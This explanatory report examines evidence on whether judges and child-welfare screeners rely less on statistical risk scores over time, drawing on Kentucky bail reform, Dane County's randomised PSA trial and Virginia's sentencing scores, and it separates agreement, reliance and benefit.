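# Why judges and screeners stop relying on risk scores over time: the evidence on human use of statistical predictions

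## What is a risk score, and how can we tell whether a judge relies on it?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, based on past cases. American courts use risk scores when setting bail, sentencing, and supervising people on probation. Some child-welfare agencies use them to decide which reports of abuse to investigate. In nearly all of these settings, the score is advice that a judge or social worker reads with the rest of the file before making the decision.

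Studies of bail in Kentucky, sentencing in Virginia and child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania report that introducing a risk score affected decisions most at the start and less over time. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied Kentucky, told The Intercept in 2020, "Judges were going back to their prior ways." Testing her statement requires being clear about what judges are shown and what would count as relying on it.

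### From arrest to the bail hearing

Suppose the police arrest a 30-year-old for shoplifting. The defendant has no convictions and no other pending charge, but missed a court date last year in a case that the prosecutor later dropped. Before the first hearing, court staff use this record to calculate a risk score. In many counties they use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky first piloted in 2013.

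The PSA uses nine factors, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that publishes the instrument. The factors are age at arrest; whether the current offence is violent; whether another charge was pending; earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions; missed court dates in the past two years; missed court dates before that; and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA does not use race or gender. It uses four of the factors to predict failure to appear in court, seven to predict a new arrest, and five to predict a new violent arrest.

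Each factor carries points. According to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PSA Scoring Grids*, one missed court date in the past two years adds two points for failure to appear and one for new arrest. Our defendant has no other points on either scale. Two points convert to a 3 on the six-step failure-to-appear scale, and one point converts to a 2 on the new-arrest scale. The defendant has no points toward the violence flag, which requires at least four. A second recent missed date would raise the failure-to-appear points to four and the new-arrest points to two, but the new-arrest score would stay the same because one point and two points both convert to a 2.

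APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to do this sum by hand or to merge the three scores into one. The report to the court must also show the result for each factor, so a judge can see that a single missed court date produced the score of 3.

Almost all current risk assessment instruments are weighted checklists (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). The weights come from records of earlier defendants, and factors more strongly associated with later trouble carry more points. The scores rank people moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts and prediction, cites a survey of six pretrial instruments whose "area under the curve" ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later missed court or was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly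 chosen person who did neither. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

Local officials write a separate policy that pairs risk scores with actions, and the action paired with a given score is the recommendation. These policies differ a good deal. The Movement Alliance Project, an advocacy group that interviewed officials around the country between 2017 and 2019, was told that in Contra Costa County, California, a low score meant release on a promise to return, with more check-ins at each higher level. In Los Angeles, probation staff recommended release for scores below 15 on a scale that ran to 99. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, staff could release people with low or moderate scores without a judge seeing the case. The cutoff, the score at which the recommendation changes, is therefore a policy choice, and officials can move it without changing the predictions.

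*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer may mention how long the defendant has lived in the area, a job, or family nearby, and the prosecutor may add something about the arrest or the criminal history. If staff have supplied the PSA, the judge also has a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them. The judge can order a "signature bond", which is release on a signed promise with no money down, or set cash bail in any amount. Either may come with conditions such as monitoring. The judge can accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. A decision that departs from it is called an override, and counties differ in how much effort an override takes.

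A child-abuse hotline follows a similar sequence. A teacher phones about a child who keeps coming to school with bruises, and the screener who takes the call must either screen the report in, so that a caseworker investigates, or close it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software searches county records on the people named in the call and produces a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. The screener considers the score along with what the caller said. At the highest scores, county policy calls for an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it.

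### Agreement, reliance and benefit

Agreement, reliance and benefit are easy to confuse. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. Reliance is how much seeing the score or recommendation changes the decision. Benefit is any improvement in results from following the score or recommendation, such as fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail.

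Agreement between the judge and the tool is the easiest measure of reliance to count and the most misleading. Suppose a tool recommends release in 88% of cases, and a judge who never looks at it releases 80% of defendants. If the two are statistically independent, both favour release in 0.88 × 0.80 = 70.4% of cases and both oppose it in 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4%. They agree in about 73% of cases even though the judge does not rely on the tool at all.

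Assuming that the judge and the tool decide independently also gives an unrealistically low baseline for agreement. Both use the defendant's criminal history, so they will tend to agree. With the same two release rates, agreement could reach 92% without the judge ever seeing the score, if the tool recommended release for everyone the judge released.

Officials in three counties told the Movement Alliance Project how often decisions matched the recommendation: 93% in Douglas County, Kansas, 80% in DeKalb County, Illinois, and 76% for one month in Polk County, Iowa. These rates don't measure how much the recommendation affected the decisions. Most of the places the group asked had no figures. A 2019 Pretrial Justice Institute survey, which the group cites, found that only 52% of jurisdictions with a decision framework tracked matches.

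The problem is worse for claims about change over time, because agreement can change even when reliance doesn't. If the judge in the example, who never used the tool, became stricter after a notorious crime and released 70% of defendants instead of 80%, agreement would drop from 73% to 65%. An observer who saw only the agreement rates would wrongly report that the judge was relying on the tool less.

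The best real example of separating these quantities is a randomised trial in Dane County. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the PSA recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the PSA and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

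The 75.5% match rate can be split into three parts. In the unscored cases, the recommendation was a signature bond 63.5% of the time and the judge ordered one 74.8% of the time, so the two would agree about 57% of the time by chance. Roughly 13 more points seem to reflect the judge and the formula using similar facts. Only the remaining 5.6 points are due to reliance. Even specialists can easily confuse agreement with reliance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review says judges in the scored group followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but in these interim data that is the match rate for cases where the judge saw no recommendation.

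It is harder to establish whether the 5.6 points did any good because of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for some people and the decision itself determines which. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the Dane County work, D'Amour (2025) attributes the core difficulty to the data, which come from the same decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

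Random assignment lets the trial estimate the difference between the two groups' error rates, but not either rate itself. A judge's error is visible when a released defendant misses court or offends, but hidden when the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved. The number of hidden errors equals the number of all defendants who would have behaved on release, minus the number who were released and did behave. The first number is unknown, but because staff in effect assigned cases at random, it should be the same proportion of each group. It therefore cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

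The judge relied on the PSA a little, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to the accuracy of decisions. They also found that following the recommendation in every case would have tended to do worse than the judge, mainly by setting cash bail for people who did not need it. Accuracy here covers only whether cash bail went to people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a new offence, and leaves out anything else a judge might properly care about.

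Virginia is a second case of reliance without measurable benefit. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. So a decline in reliance would not necessarily be a loss.

### Measuring whether reliance falls

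The claim under test is that judges rely heavily on a risk score after it is introduced and less later. The claim is wrong if judges ignored the score from the start, or if they gave it modest weight at first and the same weight five years later. A drop in a court's average reliance doesn't by itself show that individual judges went back to their old habits, because judges who liked the score may have retired and been replaced by sceptics.

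Whether judges trust a risk score is a poor measure of whether they rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that reliance is a behaviour. People may rely on advice to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they feel about it. A survey in which judges say they have lost faith in a tool would therefore not establish that they have stopped relying on it. There are four main ways to study the behaviour itself.

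The simplest way to tell whether judges rely on a score is to compare their decisions before and after it was introduced. The comparison works best over a short window, when few other things can have changed. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares defendants booked just before and just after a large Texas county suddenly adopted scores.

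By this measure, judges have come to rely less on the score only if the gap between their actual decisions and the ones they would have made without it opens at adoption and then narrows. Researchers can only guess at what judges would have decided without the score, and the guess gets weaker every year as crime, jail crowding, the law, the judges and much else change. If the release rate rises and then falls back to its old level, judges may have stopped relying on the score, or they may still use it but have begun to see more serious cases. Researchers can improve the guess by tracking similar defendants whom the policy did not cover, provided that decisions for the two groups would have followed the same trend without the policy.

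Average rates can hide a judge's reliance on a risk score or suggest reliance where there is none. In Dane County, the judge ordered signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without the PSA and 74.4% with it. Comparing only those rates would miss the PSA's effect, because it shifted some decisions towards release and others towards cash bail, in nearly equal numbers.

One way to tell whether a judge relies on a risk score is to compare decisions just above and just below a cutoff where the recommendation changes. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. People just below the cutoff are much like people just above it, so if decisions change abruptly at that point, the recommendation is the likely cause. The estimate is the share of people who receive a given decision just on one side of the cutoff, minus the share just on the other side.

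Virginia's sentencing score for nonviolent offenders has a cutoff, so researchers can compare defendants just on either side of it. The state set the cutoff to identify the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk. For anyone below it, the judge's cover sheet has a ticked box recommending alternative punishment, which means diversion from jail or prison, or in some cases a shorter jail term instead of prison. In their 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion received it. Judges' agreement with the score was low, but they still measurably relied on it, the reverse of the Dane County case.

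This method suits the study of change because an analyst can estimate the jump separately for each year, without working out what judges would have done if the score had never existed. If judges stop relying on the score over time, the jump should be large in the early years and smaller later. Comparing years requires a fixed cutoff, because moving it changes which defendants are near it, and Virginia raised its cutoff by three points in July 2004. The people filling in the worksheets must also not adjust scores to move defendants across the cutoff. Finally, the jump measures only the effect of the recommendation on defendants near the cutoff. Virginia judges could find the exact score by turning past the cover sheet, and a judge who used it to be gradually stricter with higher-scoring defendants would be relying on the score heavily but might show no jump at all.

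**Random assignment.** If chance decides which cases come with a score, any systematic difference between scored and unscored decisions reflects reliance on the score, without any assumptions about trends or cutoffs. If judges stop relying on scores over time, that difference should be wide in early hearings and narrower in late ones. Dane County's staff assigned scores this way for about 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and Imai and colleagues' first analysis covered hearings from the first 12 months. Even a narrowing gap would be ambiguous, because the same judge handles both kinds of case. After a year of seeing scores, a judge may have learned which facts count toward them and may weigh those facts the same way in cases without a score. The gap would then narrow even though the judge was still following the tool's scoring rules.

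**Weight of advice.** Laboratory researchers usually ask for a judgement, show the advice, and then ask again. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Say a screener puts the risk to a child at 40%, sees a score equivalent to 20%, and settles on 30%. The weight given to the score is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.5, meaning the screener moved halfway toward it. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and erratic when the two are close. The equivalent for yes-or-no decisions is the "switch percentage", which *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes as how often people change an initial decision to match the advice.

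To support the claim that reliance declines, this measure would have to show the same people giving advice a high weight at first and a lower weight later, with the quality of the advice about the same. It is the most direct of the four measures, but also the furthest from courtroom practice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept good machine advice and reject bad advice, 20 of which used novices. Judges and screeners seldom record a decision before they see the score, and requiring them to do so might change how they decide, because people dislike reversing a decision they have written down.

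*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates the switch percentage without a first answer by comparing people who saw advice with a control group who did not. It treats the control group's disagreement with the advice as the room for change. The paper does this case by case. Courts cannot, because only one judge decides each bail hearing, but they can make a cruder estimate from all their cases together. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was not shown and 24.5% when it was. So although the judge agreed with the visible recommendation in 75.5% of cases, showing it produced a net reduction in disagreements of a little under a fifth.

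## What happened in Kentucky's bail hearings after scores became mandatory?

Kentucky's inmate population grew by 45% between 2000 and 2010, compared with 13% for state prisons nationally, according to *Public Safety and Offender Accountability Act (HB 463)*, a summary of the reform the legislature passed in 2011. Most of the act dealt with sentencing, parole and probation, but a few sections on bail paired the state's pretrial risk score with a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail.

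Kentucky had scored defendants since 1976, McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write in a brief for the American Constitution Society that courts had used the scores inconsistently. So Kentucky doesn't cleanly show how judges respond when they first receive risk scores. The main change in 2011 was what the state told judges to do with the scores.

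The version in use from March 2011 to July 2013 had twelve questions worth up to 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges saw the category but not the score. The shoplifting defendant with one missed court date and no convictions would have scored two points, which meant low risk. Without a verified local address and means of support, the same defendant would have had five points, still low. A pending case would have added seven more, for a total of 12, and the recommendation would still have been release. McKay reports that in the months before the law took effect, 90% of cases scored low or moderate.

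Within 24 hours of a booking in Kentucky, a pretrial officer presents the case to a judge, usually by phone, and the judge decides on bail within a few minutes, without a prosecutor's review (Albright, 2025, *No Money Bail, No Problems*). The judge can release the defendant on recognizance, with no sum attached, or on an unsecured bond, which the defendant may have to pay only after missing court or breaking other terms. Both are forms of non-financial release. The other common option is money bail, which the defendant must pay before leaving jail. Kentucky outlawed commercial bail bonding in 1976, so the money has to come from the defendant or someone the defendant knows.

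### What House Bill 463 required

Under the act, a court "shall order" non-financial release for a defendant who poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is unlikely to endanger others. For moderate risk, the court must do the same but also consider conditions such as electronic monitoring or drug testing. In practice, the act left judges' discretion intact because the judge decides whether the defendant poses a low or moderate risk. A judge who thought the score understated the risk could find a higher risk and set cash bail. The release section required written reasons only for denying a defendant the $100-a-day credit toward bail for time spent in jail.

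Researchers usually date the mandatory use of the score to June 2011, when a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes titled *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant* took effect. The section's original wording did not mention the score, although nearby sections on supervision and monitoring did. An amendment that took effect on July 12, 2012, added the explicit instruction that the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment." The use of non-financial release was already falling by then, so the legislature strengthened the rule during the decline, and judges did not drift back because of a relaxed rule. The same wording was still in the statutes in January 2025.

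### The first effect

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, followed about 1.03 million criminal cases from July 2009, two years before the law, to July 2016, five years after it. The law covered the whole state at once, so no Kentucky judges remained under the old rules as a comparison group. Stevenson instead tracked bail decisions and releases by date and looked for abrupt shifts when the rules changed.

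Non-financial release jumped when the law took effect, and by far the most for the defendants whom the recommendation covered.

| Risk group | Non-financial release before the law | Just after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 57% | +22 points |
| Moderate | 15% | 31% | +16 points |
| High | 5% | 7% | +2 points |

High-risk defendants had no recommendation attached to their scores, and judges treated them almost as before. If judges had become more lenient that summer for unrelated reasons, the rate for this group would probably have changed more, even allowing for its low starting point. The evidence for an initial effect is strong, and Albright's separate comparison of defendants on either side of the high-risk cutoff also supports it.

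The table also shows that judges often departed from the recommendation, even when it had the most influence. After the law, 43% of low-risk and 69% of moderate-risk defendants still did not get non-financial release. Judges were already giving 35% of low-risk defendants non-financial release before the law, so only the 22-point rise is evidence that they relied on the combination of score, recommendation and legal duty. The rise does not show how much judges learned from the score itself.

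Across all defendants, non-financial release rose by 13 percentage points, but release within three days of booking rose by only 4. The gap arises because many of the people now released without paying would previously have paid a modest sum and left anyway. Assuming the law kept no one in jail who would otherwise have been released, about nine of every thirteen extra non-financial releases went to people who would have been out within three days regardless. They kept their money, which matters to a poor defendant, but the jail population hardly changed.

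Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. So the initial reliance on the recommendation did not achieve what supporters of risk scores had hoped for, which was fewer defendants in jail with no loss of public safety.

Stevenson and Doleac calculate that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

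Judges also varied widely around the statewide average. The median judge gave non-financial release to only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, while some judges gave it to more than 70% and others to virtually none. The last group had not been relying on the scores, so any return to old habits must have happened among judges who had changed their habits. The statewide average does not show which judges those were.

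### The decline

The rate of non-financial release began to fall almost immediately after its 2011 peak. It rose again by a smaller amount in July 2013, when Kentucky replaced its twelve questions with the PSA, and then fell once more. By January 2016, judges had reversed more than half of the original 13-point gain.

Judges set low cash bail less often just after the law, then more often again as non-financial release declined. This would fit a return to an old routine for minor cases, in which judges set bail at a few hundred dollars and assumed that the defendant would find the money. If judges had suddenly become afraid of dangerous defendants, they would more likely have set high bail.

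Even small bail amounts keep people in jail. Albright studied a later Kentucky programme for people facing minor charges, whose bail was also typically in the hundreds of dollars. Of the people the programme spared from money bail, 47% got out within a day when they otherwise would not have.

Stevenson describes the decline as judges returning "to their previous habits". The timing of the rises and falls supports this reading. A slow trend in crime or poverty might lower the rate of non-financial release over several years, but it would not produce a sharp rise at each change in the rules and a fall after each one. The 2013 episode strengthens this evidence because it repeats the pattern at a different date.

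The PSA's arrival was not an exact repetition because the new instrument dropped the questions about a defendant's address, income and drug use, and sorted people differently. Some of the 2013 rise could have come from defendants moving into a lower risk category, even if judges treated each category as before. The later fall is harder to explain that way unless the mix of defendants also changed after July 2013.

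### Did judges stop relying on the score?

Non-financial release plainly fell. It is less clear how much of the fall came from judges giving the recommendation less weight.

The best-known figure for the decline, the loss of more than half the gain, covers all defendants together, while Stevenson gives the initial jump separately for each risk group. An overall rate can fall when the mix of defendants gets riskier, even if judges treat each group the same. Based on the table's rates for just after the law, losing half of the 13-point gain, or 6.5 points, this way would require roughly a quarter of all defendants to move from the low-risk to the moderate-risk group, because the two rates are 26 points apart. Alternatively, 13% of all defendants would have to move from low to high risk. Shifts of that size within five years seem unlikely without a change in the scoring, so a riskier mix probably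 explains some of the decline at most.

According to Right on Crime, a campaign for criminal-justice reform, a state working group reported in December 2017 that the use of money bail for low-risk defendants had risen from 22% to 31% between 2012 and 2016. This is the most direct sign that the decline reached the people the law most clearly meant to release. But the 22% does not fit easily with Stevenson's finding that 43% of low-risk defendants did not get non-financial release just after the law, so the two sources probably define the groups or the bail decisions differently. The PSA also changed the meaning of "low risk" between 2012 and 2016. For these reasons, we can trust the direction of the change more than its size.

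The mix of cases could also have changed in ways that the risk categories don't capture. House Bill 463 required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. If officers adopted the practice gradually, the easiest cases would have dropped out of bail hearings over time, leaving judges with more serious charges in every risk category. The figures above don't show how large this effect was, but it would have moved them in the same direction as a loss of reliance.

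The fall in the overall release rate is a stronger reason for caution. In Kentucky's non-rural areas, the rate fell from about 70% to 55% over the years Stevenson studied, nearly four times the law's initial effect on release. Stevenson and Doleac add that, within a couple of years, the state's release rate was lower than before the reform.

Some of Kentucky's gain in non-financial release survived while total release fell below its old level. A return to old habits would not produce that result by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the law 35% of defendants got non-financial release and 45% of the rest paid their bail within three days, for a total of about 64%. If the law's effect then partly faded, leaving non-financial release at 40% but total release at 60%, only a third of defendants with money bail (20 of every 60) could be getting out in time, down from 45%. In Kentucky,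 too, defendants with money bail must have become less likely to get out, unless people on non-financial bonds were suddenly waiting much longer to leave jail. Perhaps judges set higher amounts, defendants had less money, or the charges were more serious, all of which are different from ignoring the recommendation.

Whatever lowered the release rate may also have lowered non-financial release, in which case comparing 2016 with 2011 overstates how much judges stopped relying on the scores. If non-financial release would have fallen by 7 points without the law, the law's full 13-point effect could still have been in place in January 2016. If it would have stayed level without the law, judges had undone more than half of the effect by then. Stevenson warns that the causes of such long trends are hard to identify.

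She found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends in different regions. Regional trends therefore affected one of her main conclusions. They could matter as much for the apparent decline in reliance, especially if the cities were becoming stricter for reasons unrelated to the law.

Comparing defendants just below and just above the high-risk cutoff could separate judges' reliance on the score from these trends. But the cutoff, between 13 and 14 points, lasted only until July 2013, when the PSA replaced the old score. The comparison could therefore show whether the recommendation influenced judges less over the first two years, but not through 2016.

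Judges probably did come to rely less on the scores, since the quick fall after each peak and the return of low cash bail are hard to explain otherwise. How much less is much less certain. The "more than half" figure is best read as the share of the gain in non-financial release that disappeared, whatever the cause, and turnover among judges may explain some of that decline.

### Kentucky after 2016

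Later figures are hard to combine with Stevenson's because Kentucky began taking easy cases away from judges. Between September 2013 and January 2017, the state phased in Administrative Release, a programme under which staff automatically release some defendants on recognizance without asking a judge. Defendants qualify if they face certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours and have a composite risk score below 8 on a scale of 2 to 12. The composite appears to be the sum of the PSA's two six-step scores, so the shoplifting defendant, with a 3 and a 2, would have a 5 and be released automatically.

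About 21% of all cases met the programme's conditions. Including automatic releases in a statewide average raises the rate of non-financial release even if judges' behaviour doesn't change. Excluding them makes judges appear stricter, because the remaining cases are harder. The programme overlapped with Stevenson's period but probably had a limited effect on her January 2016 figure, because Albright counts 21 counties that adopted it before November 2015, and about 80 of the state's 120 counties joined during 2016.

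Albright's data also give a glimpse of how judges handled these easy cases, with minor charges and scores below the programme's limit, between mid-2014 and the programme's arrival in each county. Three to five years after the law, judges still set money bail in 32.9% of them. They ordered release on recognizance in only 19.8%, but most of the remaining defendants received unsecured bonds, which the law also treats as acceptable. In total, roughly two-thirds of the defendants got some form of non-financial release.

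The automatic programme raised the rate of release on recognizance by about 50 percentage points. The effect grew over the first three quarters after a county adopted the programme, which Albright attributes to early-adopting counties getting better at running it. Nine months is too short to compare with the five years after House Bill 463, the 2011 law. Still, there was no early slump like the one that followed that law, and judges could not have caused one because release was automatic.

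The available figures suggest that non-financial release leveled off in the cases judges continued to decide. Defendants were offered non-financial bonds about 39% of the time in 2017, according to state court data in The Advocate-Messenger's *Study says Kentucky's 50th Circuit Court has been discriminating against poor defendants*. *Disparate Justice*, from the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, puts the share of cases with non-financial release at 40% in 2018. Two adjacent years can't establish a trend, but they show no sign that non-financial release was still falling sharply.

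Comparing those levels with Stevenson's would not reliably show a further rise or fall, because the 2018 figure leaves out automatic releases and seems to count cases differently. The Center reports that 124,102 cases, or 57% of the total, had money bail, which implies about 218,000 cases in a year. Stevenson's 1.03 million cases over seven years average about 147,000 a year. One arrest can involve several court cases, and the Kentucky Court of Justice cautions in *Release Decisions and Outcomes Cases Booked CY 2017-2021 Statewide* that a defendant released in one case may still be in jail because of another.

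The 2018 data are more useful for showing how unevenly the law worked across counties. Non-financial release ranged from 5% of cases in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County. Marshall County, which borders McCracken, had a rate of 51%, ten times as high under the same statute and risk instrument. Differences in charges and defendants may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. In some counties, the recommendation may never have had much influence on judges.

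The comparison becomes harder still from April 2020, when the Kentucky Supreme Court widened automatic release to reduce the spread of COVID-19 in jails (Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, 2020). This moved even more decisions away from judges, so any later change in the statewide release rate would reflect both the emergency rules and judges' decisions in their remaining cases. A fair test of how much judges relied on the scores after 2016 would need to follow the same judges on the same kinds of cases and count automatic releases separately.

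## Did judges in Virginia also use sentencing scores less over time?

Changes in how much judges rely on risk scores are easier to study in Virginia than in Kentucky. Virginia's sentencing scores cover only some felonies, so researchers can use other defendants for comparison, and the state has a database of felony sentences going back to 1995. The nonviolent score's cutoff also lets researchers track the effect of the recommendation over time.

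### Virginia's two scores

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission had to identify the lowest-risk offenders. It piloted a score in six judicial circuits and launched a revised version statewide on July 1, 2002.

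According to Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, the commission built this score from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. It predicts whether someone will have a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Defendants get points for the type of offence, age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. The score applies only to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who have no violent conviction and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. Diversion means probation or a shorter jail term if the guidelines recommend more than 12 months in prison, and a sentence without jail or prison if they recommend jail.

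The score for sex offences, in use since July 2001, works in the opposite direction. The commission developed it from 579 cases to predict rearrest for a sex offence or another crime against a person within five years. A low score leaves the recommended sentencing range unchanged, but a high score raises the top of the range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three cutoffs the defendant passes.

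Judges can easily disregard either score. They must give a written reason for sentencing outside the guidelines, but a diversion recommendation only adds to the sentences that count as within them. Garrett and Monahan (2020) point out in *Judging Risk* that a judge who sends a low-risk defendant to prison for the usual term therefore does not have to explain why.

Judges also share the sentencing decision with prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the lawyers have already negotiated. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the risk worksheet, and the lawyers can use the result while bargaining. Judges' apparent reliance on the score may therefore partly reflect prosecutors' reliance on it.

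### The effect in the first two years

At the nonviolent cutoff, Stevenson and Doleac found gaps of 6 percentage points in incarceration and about 23% in sentence length. The recommendation itself seems to have caused these gaps. Defendants on either side of the cutoff were similar in age, race, gender, criminal record and guideline sentence, so there was no sign that officials had adjusted scores to get particular people below it. The sex-offence score also affected sentencing. Defendants just above its first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below, and their sentences were about 34% longer.

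The later figures are less precise. In the *Online Appendix* to the 2024 journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate the nonviolent gap at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The standard error is 0.81 months, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from about five days to more than three months.

Judges followed only 44% of the diversion recommendations. They also diverted 16% of the defendants who scored too high to get one.

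Stevenson and Doleac also found that the score affected sentences for defendants far from the cutoff, at least in its first two years. No one had calculated scores for defendants sentenced before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac estimated those scores from age, offence and criminal history. After adoption, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. In the appendix's version of this test, sentence length rose about 30% more steeply with predicted risk after adoption than before.

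To find the overall effect, they used a second design, difference-in-differences. They took the change in outcomes for eligible defendants after July 2002 and subtracted the change for ineligible defendants over the same period. The two groups had followed similar trends in earlier years, as this method requires.

By this test, the nonviolent score did not reduce incarceration. In the appendix, the estimated rise in incarceration is 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.8), and the estimated rise in new felony convictions within three years is 0.8 points (standard error 0.5). The later estimate is too uncertain to support the small but statistically significant rise in reoffending that the 2019 paper reported. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as information too. They became more lenient with low scorers and harsher with everyone else, and the two changes cancelled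 out.

For sex offences, the score could only raise the recommended maximum, yet incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient.

They found no clear change in racial disparities across the state, though the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants relative to white ones. In the courts that responded most to the score, the 2019 paper found that the chance of incarceration for Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their sentences grew by about 17%. The evidence is stronger for the increase in sentence length than for the increase in incarceration.

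### Why judges spared young defendants

Virginia's original statewide score added 13 points for defendants under 30, but only nine for defendants who had been incarcerated five or more times as adults. A 22-year-old with no record therefore got more points for age than a 45-year-old got for five stays in jail or prison.

This is reasonable as a prediction, because young people reoffend more. But sentencing is also about blame, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and more easily led by friends, and many will stop committing crimes as they grow up. Being young therefore raises a defendant's predicted risk but lowers the punishment many judges think the defendant deserves, so a judge can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

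Judges' decisions fit this explanation. In the 2019 paper, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. The later appendix compares sentence lengths, and young defendants' sentences were still roughly 23% shorter after also accounting for the judge and a second, more detailed estimate of risk. The second estimate explained almost none of this gap, though it might have explained some if judges had been lenient only because they had better information about who was dangerous.

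Adopting the score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed its recommendations, the increase would have been between 8 and 16 points, depending on how the simulation in the appendix turns recommendations into sentences. Judges prevented much of that increase by overriding the score, but they also gave up some of the crime reduction it might have achieved, since age is one of its best predictors.

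This conflict helps explain why agreement with the score was low from the start. It doesn't readily explain a decline, because judges' views about youth were about the same in 2002 as in 2005. It could explain a decline only if judges needed a year or two to notice how heavily the score counted age.

### Testing for a decline

The best evidence on change over time is a series of cutoff estimates in the 2019 paper. Stevenson and Doleac repeated the cutoff comparison in overlapping two-year windows, using scores within seven points of the cutoff. The first window covered fiscal years 2003–2004 (July 2002 to June 2004), and each later window began one year after the previous one. The gap in sentence length at the cutoff was largest in the first window and smaller in the second. In most later windows, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) included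 zero. The results were similar for narrower and wider ranges of scores, and for incarceration instead of sentence length.

A general turn toward harsher decisions should not distort these estimates much, unlike the Kentucky figures, because it would affect defendants on both sides of the cutoff.

Still, an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that judges had stopped relying on the score. On the logarithm-like scale that the appendix uses for sentence length, the gap in the first two years was 0.235, with a standard error of 0.111. With the same standard error, an estimate 8% smaller would have had an interval that included zero, because the cutoff is 1.96 × 0.111, or about 0.218.

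Two estimates this imprecise are also hard to tell apart. If they are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.111, or 0.157. Even a fall from 0.235 to zero would be only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Combining several later windows gives better evidence, but if four that didn't overlap averaged zero, the fall would be about 1.9 standard errors, still just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 2019 paper's first estimate was more precise than the appendix's, so these calculations may understate the evidence somewhat. A real decline is still more likely than not, but it's hard to tell from the data whether reliance on the scores halved or disappeared.

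The early drop also coincided with a change in the cutoff. The first two windows share fiscal 2004, so the drop must come from the difference between fiscal 2003 and fiscal 2005. Virginia raised the cutoff by three points on the first day of fiscal 2005, so the first window used the old cutoff throughout, and every window from 2005–2006 onward used a later one. Defendants near the new cutoff had slightly higher scores, and judges may have been less willing to divert them.

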